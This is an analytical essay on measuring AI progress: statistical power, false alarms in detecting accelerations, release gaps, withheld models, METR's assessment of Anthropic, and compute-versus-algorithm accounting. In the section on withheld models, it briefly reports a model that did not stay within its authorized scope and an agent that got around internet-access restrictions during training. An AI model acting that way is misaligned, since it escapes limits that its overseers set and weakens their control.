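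The four metrics were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, two lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each metric, so the study couldn't determine a growth rate.

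Epoch AI repeated the comparison with the data prepared in four ways. One way was to draw a straight line between each record and the next, which prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four.

A single straight line predicted WeirdML scores best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent training hasn't focused on. But only about a year of data came from before reasoning models, which is too little to judge whether the pace changed. If WeirdML had s = 2 and m = 8, the old slope would have a standard error of 2.4 points a year. Even with unlimited later data, a test for a change in slope would have 80% power only for changes of about 7 points a year or more. The ECI's acceleration, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, was barely that large.

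The study is better evidence against a plateau before 2026 than against a recent slowdown. Five of its eight curves can only bend upwards, and none levels off at a limit. The pair of lines and the line with one possible break can both represent a slowdown. But the scores are averages over many forecasts, most of which were made before any slowdown in the last few months could have affected the results.

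### An early alarm with many false positives

Epoch AI's simulations of a combined index detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. This seems to contradict the power calculation, by which a doubling from 15 to 30 points a year should take seven months to detect when s = 2 and m = 8.

The detection rule is part of the explanation. It fitted two lines and reported an acceleration if the ratio of their slopes passed a threshold, without checking whether chance could explain the ratio. When Epoch AI ran the rule on simulated data with no acceleration, the rule raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. In the power formula, accepting 38% false alarms instead of 5% shortens the seven months to about four.

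The simulated data were also plentiful. An example in the paper has 600 models over ten years, each with scores on a quarter of 30 benchmarks. Noise had by far the largest effect on detection time, and an eightfold increase made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also slower if only a quarter of the models accelerated.

An alarm that is wrong so often is weak evidence by itself. Suppose the pace really doubles in one period out of ten and the rule always detects it. Over 100 periods, the rule would produce 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be right. Epoch AI recommends using the method only to flag possible accelerations for further study. On real data, Epoch AI found that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just below the rule's threshold of 2.

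A similar rule for slowdowns, with the same false-alarm rate, would have declared many that never happened.

### The choice of window

METR's estimate of the doubling time on its original task suite depends on where the data start. It is 196 days for data since 2019, 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. At those rates, the time horizon grows 3.6-fold, 4.6-fold and 10-fold a year, respectively.

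Sixfold growth over the next year, a doubling time of 140 days, would be much slower than the trend since 2024 but faster than either of the longer-term trends.

A short window picks up a recent change sooner, but the slope fitted to it is much less certain. With the same number of models a year and the same scatter, a slope fitted to two years of data has a standard error more than six times that of one fitted to seven years.

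A break test can help choose the window, but an analyst who picks the starting date because it gives a striking result has searched for a break and needs the higher threshold. Fixing the comparison period before the new results arrive is safer. For instance, an analyst could state in advance that a slowdown means a doubling time significantly longer than 165 days over the next 18 months.

### Repeated looks and shared errors

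People test AI trends whenever a new model comes out, and each test is another chance for a false alarm. If the pace is steady and an analyst runs 12 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Monthly tests of the same growing series share most of their data, so the real figure is lower but still well above 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 12 tests, each one must be significant at the 0.42% level, which makes the wait to detect a change about 20% longer. It is harder to correct for people who run tests on different measures and publish only when they find a break. Testing four independent metrics once each at the 5% level gives a 19% chance of at least one false alarm.

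Growth in both the ECI and METR's horizons sped up in 2024, but their agreement is weaker evidence of a real change than it seems, because they measure many of the same models. Both can jump if a developer trains a model heavily on coding, and both stay flat if a strong model comes out late.

In Epoch AI's data, a straight line predicting the logarithm of a model's time horizon from its estimated capability explained 85% of the variation in the horizons. Much of that is because both measures rise over time, so it doesn't show how strongly their errors are related. Still, it suggests that using both measures adds limited information over using one.

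Averaging two indices with equally large, independent errors shortens the wait to detect a change of pace by about 21%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging shortens it by only 3%. A metric based on a different kind of work would be a more useful check, even if it were somewhat noisier.

### The supposed pause in global warming

Climate scientists had a similar dispute about a "hiatus" in global warming in the early 2000s. In HadCRUT4, a widely used temperature record, warming slowed from 0.017°C a year in 1972–2000 to 0.003°C a year in 2001–2014.

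Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, tested whether the slowdown in global warming from 2001 to 2014 was more than noise. They generated 10,000 artificial temperature series in which the old trend and year-to-year variation continued. For a 14-year period picked at random, the chance of a trend as low as the real one was less than 2%. But people noticed 2001–2014 because warming was slow, so the relevant figure is the chance of a stretch that slow appearing anywhere in the series. At least one appeared in 31% of the artificial series. When the test used NASA's temperature record instead, the figure was 73%.

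Many people who claimed a pause made a second mistake. They fitted separate trend lines that didn't meet in 2001, then compared only the slopes, ignoring the extra freedom that the jump between the lines gave the fit. The Chow test allows for that freedom, and gave a p-value of 0.06 for HadCRUT4 and 0.30 for the record from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. Neither is significant at the 5% level, even before correcting for the choice of period. When Rahmstorf and colleagues required the lines to meet, none of the five temperature records showed a change with even 80% confidence.

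Three record-hot years from 2014 to 2016 then led people to ask whether warming had accelerated. Rahmstorf and colleagues found no significant evidence of that either, but noted that later data might show an acceleration starting around 2014. Using data up to 2023, Beaulieu and colleagues estimated that warming had been 53% faster since 2012. The t statistic was 1.53, far below the 3.108 needed for significance when the date of the change is chosen by searching the data. The warming rate would have had to more than double to reach that threshold. They calculated that a 35% change in pace around 2010, in either direction, would become detectable only around 2035.

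Reducing the noise allowed earlier detection. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (March 2026), Foster and Rahmstorf found that adding 2024 to the raw data was still not enough to detect an acceleration. They then subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun. In the adjusted data, warming had accelerated with over 98% confidence in all five temperature records, and the pace changed in 2013 or 2014. If they are right, the acceleration had already begun when the 2017 paper correctly reported no significant evidence of it.

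Their two tests also disagreed about the current rate of warming. For NASA's record, a smooth curve put it at 0.27°C per decade, and a line with a break put it at 0.36°C. Both tests rejected a constant rate, but the two estimates can't both be right. Similarly, the ECI's acceleration in 2024 leaves open how fast it is rising now.

Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the methods generally sound but notes that the confidence levels don't account for uncertainty in the noise removal, which leaves some natural variation in the adjusted data. He adds that the study doesn't identify what caused the acceleration, which forecasters would need to know to predict whether it will continue.

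AI researchers can reduce noise in a similar way by testing every model with the same software and computing budget and by correcting faulty answer keys. Halving the scatter would shorten the wait to detect a change by 37%, about as much as quadrupling the number of models. But adjusting old scores after seeing the trend can create or remove a break in it, so researchers should set the adjustment rules first.

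## Release gaps and unreleased models

On a chart of the best AI models, the flat stretches between records can look like small plateaus. Their length depends partly on when developers release their models. Developers also keep some models private for months, and public charts leave those out.

### How long records last

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-4 held the top score for about a year from March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since then, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months.

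Epoch AI's published scores confirm the count. Its table lists reasoning and non-reasoning models separately. When the two groups are combined into a single sequence, 17 models beat every earlier one, from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The 16 leads that have ended lasted between 16 and 104 days, with a median of 48.

If records arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the chance that a gap lasts longer than t months is

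P(gap > t) = e^(−λt)

Seventeen records in the 28 months to early July 2026 give a rate of 0.61 a month. At that rate, the chance that a gap exceeds four months is e^(−2.43), or 8.8%. A run of 17 gaps has a 79% chance of including at least one that long. About one run in twenty would include a gap longer than nine and a half months.

The real gaps were more regular than random arrivals would be. None reached four months, and their standard deviation was 25 days, about half their average of 52 days. With random arrivals, the two would be roughly equal. A four-month gap would therefore be more unusual than the formula implies, but still weak evidence of a plateau.

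GPT-4 held the record for 352 days. At the later rate of new records, fewer than one gap in a thousand would last that long, so records clearly came less often in 2023. But a long lead can also mean that the leader started far ahead. Anthropic's Claude 2 was 6.7 points behind GPT-4 in July 2023, and Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 seven months later. A chart of the runner-up's score would have shown continued progress while GPT-4 held the record.

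Tiny differences in score can decide how long a lead lasts. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, although each score's 90% interval is more than six points wide. If o3-pro had scored half a point lower, o3 would have led for 113 days instead of 55, and so for longer than o1 did.

A near-plateau in late 2025 was followed by a rapid rise. In the 103 days between the releases of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the ECI record rose by only 0.3 points, when a pace of 14 points a year would have added four. Someone who checked the chart just before Gemini 3 Pro came out could reasonably have suspected a stall. Gemini 3 Pro and then GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record by another 4.8 points within 24 days, bringing the average pace from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Pro to 14.7 points a year.

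### Which releases go into the trend

The same ECI history gives different growth rates depending on which points an analyst uses. The table shows the least-squares slope for three choices of points.

| Points in the fit | Growth in ECI points a year |
| --- | --- |
| Every record from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 | 13.6 |
| Every day, on straight lines drawn between those records | 12.7 |
| GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra only | 11.2 |

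GPT-4 held the record for 30% of the time between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, but that lead is only one of the 17 gaps between records, so it has little influence on a line fitted to the records. Drawing lines between records and sampling them daily, as Epoch AI did in one version of its curve comparison, gives each month equal weight.

Comparing only whole-number GPT releases hides most of the history. GPT-5 scored 23.8 points higher than GPT-4 after 29 months, an average of 9.9 points a year. But the record barely moved for the first year, then rose by more than 23 points in 17 months.

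More frequent releases can look like faster progress because the best public model is less out of date on average. Suppose developers improve their models by 15 points a year and release the newest one each January. The best public score is then, on average, 7.5 points behind the developers' best model. If they switch to a release every two months, the average gap falls to 1.25 points. The yearly average of the best public score rises by about 21 points in the year of the switch and by 15 the next year, which looks like a burst of progress followed by a slowdown even though the underlying pace never changed.

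Frequent releases can also raise the record score by chance. If two equally capable models are released and each score has a random error of 2 points, the higher score will be about 1.1 points too high on average. With ten such models, the highest will be about 3.1 points too high. The extra releases would add about two points to the record, equal to about seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year, even though no model is better.

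### Version numbers

Developers choose version numbers as they like, so the numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has improved. These examples use Epoch AI's scores.

| Earlier model | Later model | Months between releases | Gain in ECI points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 4 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 0.5 |
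| GPT-5 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro | 2 | 4.8 |
| Grok 3 | Grok 4 | 3 | 7.8 |

Anthropic's Sonnet gained more from the October 2024 update, which kept the version number 3.5, than from the move to version 4. The individual gains are uncertain, since the 90% interval for the October 2024 model alone runs from 129.9 to 138.7, but their sizes clearly don't match the changes in version number.

GPT-5 scored much higher than GPT-4 on the ECI, but OpenAI had already released most of that gain in models with other names. GPT-5 was only 2.5 points ahead of o3-pro, which had come out two months earlier. Anyone who expected the whole gain since GPT-4 to come from GPT-5 alone would have been disappointed, even if progress was on trend.

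### Four dates for one model

A model can have four different dates: when the developer finishes training it, when employees start using it, when selected outsiders get access, and when the public does. Most charts use the public release. This makes no difference to the slope if the delay before release stays the same, because the public trend is then simply the internal trend shifted to the right. If the delay changes, the slope changes too:

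public pace = internal pace × (1 − yearly change in the delay, in years)

For example, suppose internal models improve by 15 points a year and the release delay lengthens from two months to six over a year. The public pace falls to 15 × (1 − 1/3), or 10 points a year. This apparent slowdown of a third lasts only while the delay keeps growing. If the internal pace doubled while the delay grew by six months in a year, the public pace would not change.

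Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners for a long period before any public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI doesn't include the model among its record-holders, and Anthropic's only record in the first half of 2026 came with Claude Fable 5 in June. A chart of public models therefore leaves out progress that Anthropic's partners had already seen.

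Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that the ECI gain from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview corresponds to 2.86 doublings of METR's time horizon, which would raise Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to 87 hours. At one doubling every four months, that would take more than 11 months, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after releasing Opus 4.6.

This is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Two months is the gap between a public release and an announcement, and the time between the two training runs could have been longer or shorter. METR's lower bound of 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview also can't confirm the 87-hour figure.

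### Withheld models and safety pauses

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. The model exists, so its absence from public charts doesn't show that OpenAI had reached a technical limit. It also doesn't show how much better the model was than GPT-6 Astra.

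OpenAI also paused training. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused further training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access. The company said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

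A delayed release and a training pause affect the public trend differently. If a developer withholds a model for three months but keeps training, its next release can return to the earlier trend in one jump. If every developer stops training for three months and then resumes at 15 points a year, the record stays about 3.75 points lower than it would have been, but the later slope is the same. Neither causes a lasting fall in the growth rate. An indefinite halt by all the leading developers would be a real plateau, although it would result from a decision rather than a limit of the technology.

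A pause at one company may not show up in the record. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's scores, shows the record reaching 174 in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2. That is 8 points above GPT-6 Astra's 166 in September, but the exact gain is uncertain because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores when it adds models and benchmarks. For example, Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122, while Epoch AI's earlier table gives 126.

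Outsiders usually have to take a developer's word for why it delayed a model. A developer could cite safety when the model was also disappointing or too expensive to run, and the public chart would look the same. The explanation would be easier to check if the developer published test results or gave outside evaluators access to the model.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence about unreleased models comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, holding about 15 interviews and examining benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment from Anthropic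 but received free use of its models.

METR estimates that progress was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but this estimate covers only well-specified tasks. It is a judgment based on all the evidence METR saw, and METR's team did not fully agree on it.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, quotes METR's plainer version, which is that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

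Including unreleased models raised the estimate. Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document published with that model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed its higher figure to data from new models Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three such models, which METR called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October.

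The newer models also helped METR tell a lasting change of pace from a single jump. As the blogger thezvi points out, someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one large step with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Suppose the old pace was 13 points a year. Three months after a jump, models that had returned to that pace would have gained about 3 points, and models improving at 25 points a year would have gained about 6. With a typical scatter of 2 points, those gains are hard to tell apart. After six months they would be 6.5 and 12.5 points, a much clearer difference.

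*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could place an unreleased model on the timeline by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. If an analyst added private models to a public trend using that date, but dated public models by their release, the private models would be plotted too early by the usual delay between internal availability and release. With a two-month delay and growth of 15 points a year, they would seem 2.5 points above the trend even if nothing had accelerated.

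The factor of 1.9 is less certain than its interval suggests. Brinsa notes that the interval covers only errors in the models' scores, not the choice of models in the fit. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave factors from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR said that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The comparison period is another weakness. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speedup. Including models from all developers lowered the factor from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the first is right, the 1.9 is partly an artifact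 of the baseline.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speedup, though it thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. It gave little weight to polls in which staff rated their own productivity. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion, and its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

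Outsiders can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR said much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public must rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

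The redactions are a reason to treat the factor of two as one team's informed estimate. The many news reports of it add no independent support, because they all depend on the same assessment. But METR controlled its conclusions and could say where they relied on hidden evidence, so the estimate deserves more weight than a company's own claim.

### What the public scores show by themselves

Anyone can make a rough version of METR's comparison from Epoch AI's table. Anthropic's best public score rose from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 146.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, or 12.9 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 22.4 points a year, which is 1.7 times the earlier pace.

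That happens to match the figure in the Haiku 5.5 system card, but the match depends on ending the calculation at a record score. On 24 July Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which scored slightly below Fable 5. Extending the calculation to that date lowers the factor to 1.5, only because it adds another six weeks without a new record.

Part of Anthropic's gain also came from catching up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind GPT-5, the leader at the time, while Fable 5 was almost a point ahead of its best rival, GPT-5.5 Pro. Over the same period, Anthropic's best score rose by 15.6 points, and the best score among other developers rose by 11.7. According to Epoch AI, the overall ECI record has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. One company can therefore speed up a lot while the public frontier keeps advancing at about the same pace.

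Public scores set a lower limit on what developers can do but no upper limit, because developers may have better models they haven't released. Flat public scores are stronger evidence of a plateau if several competing developers keep releasing new models and none of them improves much, since a single company's delay can't explain that. If releases stop, outsiders need to know about the companies' unreleased models to tell whether progress has stopped too.

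Companies' published reports can help, but they may be out of date or too cautious. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, while one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models could plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

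## Slower inputs or smaller returns to inputs

A chart of capability can show that progress has slowed without showing why. Developers may be adding computing power more slowly, or finding fewer ways to use it better. They may also be adding as much as ever but getting less capability in return. The chart could look the same in each case, but the outlook for future progress would differ.

### The accounting

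Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If a better method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, effective compute triples without any new chips. The pace of progress is then

progress per year = return × (log c + log a)

Here c is the factor by which training compute grows each year, a is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows, and the return is the capability gained from each tenfold rise in effective compute. Logarithms are base 10.

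Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth at 5x a year for frontier training compute and 14 points a year for the ECI. If efficiency triples every year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the return is 14 / log₁₀ 15, or 11.9 points per tenfold increase in effective compute. The table starts from these values.

| Case | Compute growth | Efficiency growth | Points per tenfold rise | Progress in points a year |
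| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 5x | 3x | 11.9 | 14.0 |
| Slower compute | 2.5x | 3x | 11.9 | 10.4 |
| Slower algorithms | 5x | 1.5x | 11.9 | 10.4 |
| Smaller returns | 5x | 3x | 8.9 | 10.4 |
| No growth in compute | 1x | 3x | 11.9 | 5.7 |

Halving compute growth from 5x to 2.5x cuts progress by 26%. If algorithms weren't improving, the same change would cut it by 43%, because log 2.5 is 57% of log 5. The three middle cases all give 10.4 points a year. With the scatter and release rate assumed in the earlier power calculation, an analyst would need about a year and a half to detect the drop to that rate, and still couldn't tell from the scores alone which case was true.

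If slower compute growth is the cause, a developer can restore the old pace by growing training compute fivefold a year again. If returns have shrunk, the old pace requires effective compute to grow 38-fold a year, so training compute would have to grow nearly 13-fold a year with efficiency still tripling. If returns keep shrinking, progress could approach a plateau however much developers spend.

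A fall to 2.5x is a realistic example, because Epoch AI says the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing at that rate. Training compute has grown faster than chip sales partly because training runs have become longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and suggests that the end of this trend could slow compute growth after 2027. Without that third, growth would fall from 5x to 2.9x and progress would slow by 20%.

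Leading developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips, but only for a limited time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If a developer started at 12.5% and increased its compute 5x a year while world supply grew 2.5x a year, it would need the entire supply within three years.

### The precedent from economics

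Economists have used this kind of accounting to show that steady growth can hide falling returns. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. In many industries, it found that research effort rose substantially while productivity fell sharply. Its best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. The doubling continued, but it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed less than an eighteenth as much.

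Bloom and colleagues divide growth by the amount of research, whereas the formula for AI divides it by the growth in the logarithm of effective compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and progress stays steady, as any power law implies, their measure of the return on training compute falls by 80% a year. The logarithmic version removes that expected decline, so a fall in it means returns are diminishing faster than before.

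### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Each earlier GPT release had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had continued the pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic), according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, which seemed to support headlines that scaling was dead.

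OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), though Epoch can't give exact figures. If so, GPT-5 couldn't have shown that larger training runs had stopped producing better models, because its training run wasn't larger.

In the paper on its combined index, Epoch AI scores GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65, on a scale where the frontier gains about 0.55 a year. GPT-5 used less training compute, so dividing the gain between the two models by the change in the logarithm of training compute gives a negative return. This is absurd, because it implies that OpenAI could improve its models by training them less.

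Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as on post-training, which shapes how it behaves and solves problems. From about September 2024, new techniques for training models to reason made extra post-training much more useful. Epoch AI estimates that with these techniques, developers could match a model's performance using about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of improved post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older post-training.

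Epoch AI's figures cover only the final training run, so their fall doesn't show that compute had stopped mattering either. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 make a better comparison, because compute rose about tenfold between them. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, predicts the gain from that increase using eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months. Their methods were similar, so differences between them mostly reflect size. GPT-4.5 performed on or above the resulting trend, which is evidence against a collapse in returns to pre-training.

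That evidence is weaker than it looks, because methods had about two years to improve between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. By Epoch AI's estimates, ten times the compute should add 0.39 to a model's score, and two years of better software should add another 0.6. The actual gain was 0.49, about half the predicted total. This may be because most of the software gains in those years came from reasoning training, which GPT-4.5 lacked, or because returns to compute are smaller at that scale. Two scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

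### When a new method reaches the budget

Different kinds of compute can have different returns, and the compute spent on a new method can grow very quickly while it is still a small part of the budget. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute used for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. The table shows what that would mean for a developer who starts with 100 units of compute for pre-training and one for post-training.

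| Month | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 12 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

The total only doubles in the first eight months, but it would have to grow 5.5-fold in the next four. A budget that grows 5-fold a year grows only 1.7-fold in four months, so the developer can't keep up the pace.

Suppose a tenfold increase in either kind of compute always adds 6 points. In the first eight months, the model gains 12 points, a pace of 18 points a year. If both kinds then grow 5x a year, the pace drops to 8.4 points a year. Progress has slowed by more than half, even though the returns to each kind of compute haven't changed.

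In the first eight months, the model seems to gain 40 points per tenfold increase in total compute, and later only 12. An analyst who knew only total compute would therefore wrongly attribute the slowdown to smaller returns.

In September 2025, Epoch AI expected post-training to keep growing rapidly for not much more than another year. In November 2026, Epoch AI still reported that the ECI had risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Either post-training had not yet reached the limits of the budget, something else had compensated for its slower growth, or the slowdown was too recent to detect.

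A model can also score higher without more training by using more inference compute to reason for longer. An analyst who enters only training compute in the formula will attribute that gain to better algorithms, even though it requires extra compute for every answer.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The algorithmic term is much harder to measure than compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8x a year. It concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had.

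Epoch AI's combined-index paper (2025) gives a faster rate of algorithmic progress. It estimated the return to compute from three Llama model families, each trained with one recipe at four sizes. Then it subtracted the effect of compute from the scores of frontier models and treated the remainder as algorithmic progress. That remainder was 0.30 of the annual gain of 0.55 points, equivalent to needing one-sixth as much compute each year for the same capability.

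The estimated gain from better algorithms depends heavily on which Llama family is used to measure the return to compute. It is 4x a year with Llama 2 and 20x with Llama 3.1. A tenfold increase in compute improved the Llama 3.1 models only about 60% as much as the Llama 2 models, which leaves more of the overall progress to be explained by better algorithms. The lower return could be a sign that returns are falling, but Epoch AI couldn't explain it and was more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 estimate than of the other two.

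MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, measured something slightly different in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It estimated how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach a given benchmark score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across score levels was 16x a year, and a weighted average was about 60x.

This catch-up rate is too high to use in the accounting because, once a strong model exists, developers can train smaller ones on its answers (distillation). That makes existing capability cheaper to reproduce, but it doesn't let the largest training run reach a new level.

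The individual results behind the MIRI figures range from 2x to 30,000x a year. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, and blamed two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute. The author removed both and still got a median of 16x and a weighted average of 44x. The commenter then withdrew the claim about the two models but kept the broader objection. In practice, the author and the commenter expected similar things, since the commenter's own forecast implied that the compute needed for one score level would fall 13-fold over the following year.

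Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows how badly such calculations can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Compounded monthly for a year, that fivefold gain would become 5^12, or more than 200 million. The essay, whose author also worked on the 2024 estimate, estimates a gain of about 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x.

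The next table puts these estimates into the formula. Its last column shows how much progress would slow if compute growth fell from 5x to 2.5x a year and nothing else changed.

| Source | Efficiency growth per year | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8x | 26% |
| Epoch AI, combined index | 6x | 20% |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10x | 18% |
| MIRI, median | 16x | 16% |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60x | 12% |

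The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, but the predicted slowdowns differ only by a factor of about two because the formula uses logarithms. Even so, a forecaster should not treat the split between compute and algorithms as measured. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* explicitly assumes that each contributed half of recent progress.

Part of what analysts call algorithmic progress is better training data. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that the term is misleading because it covers all gains that compute doesn't explain. An experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* varied the training data and the model design separately, using recipes from 2019 to 2025, and found that data accounted for most of the gain. This matters for forecasts because data improvements could run out at a different time from ideas for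 better algorithms.

### Algorithmic gains that need more compute

The table assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate when compute growth slows. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small versions of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and of the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

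The benefit of an old invention can keep growing as developers scale it up. Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to about 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount for notable models in 2023 but less than the leading models used. At that scale, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data accounted for 88% of the estimated gain since 2012, measured in logarithms. Most of the other improvements they tested each gave less than a twofold gain.

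Their results also mean that the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern transformers becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but its advantage over a plain transformer stays constant at 2x.

If some algorithmic progress comes from scaling old inventions, slower compute growth reduces both terms in the formula. In the first table, halving compute growth cut progress by 26% because efficiency kept tripling. If efficiency growth slowed in proportion, the cut would be 43%.

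The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the conclusions about 2023 extrapolate from them by about five orders of magnitude. The study didn't test reasoning training or changes in data. The Epoch AI essay points out that capability had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scaling does.

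### Time horizons under slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach the proportional result by another route. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of the total, then

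growth of the time horizon = constant × growth of compute

with both growth rates measured in logarithms. Halving compute growth on this scale halves the growth of the horizon.

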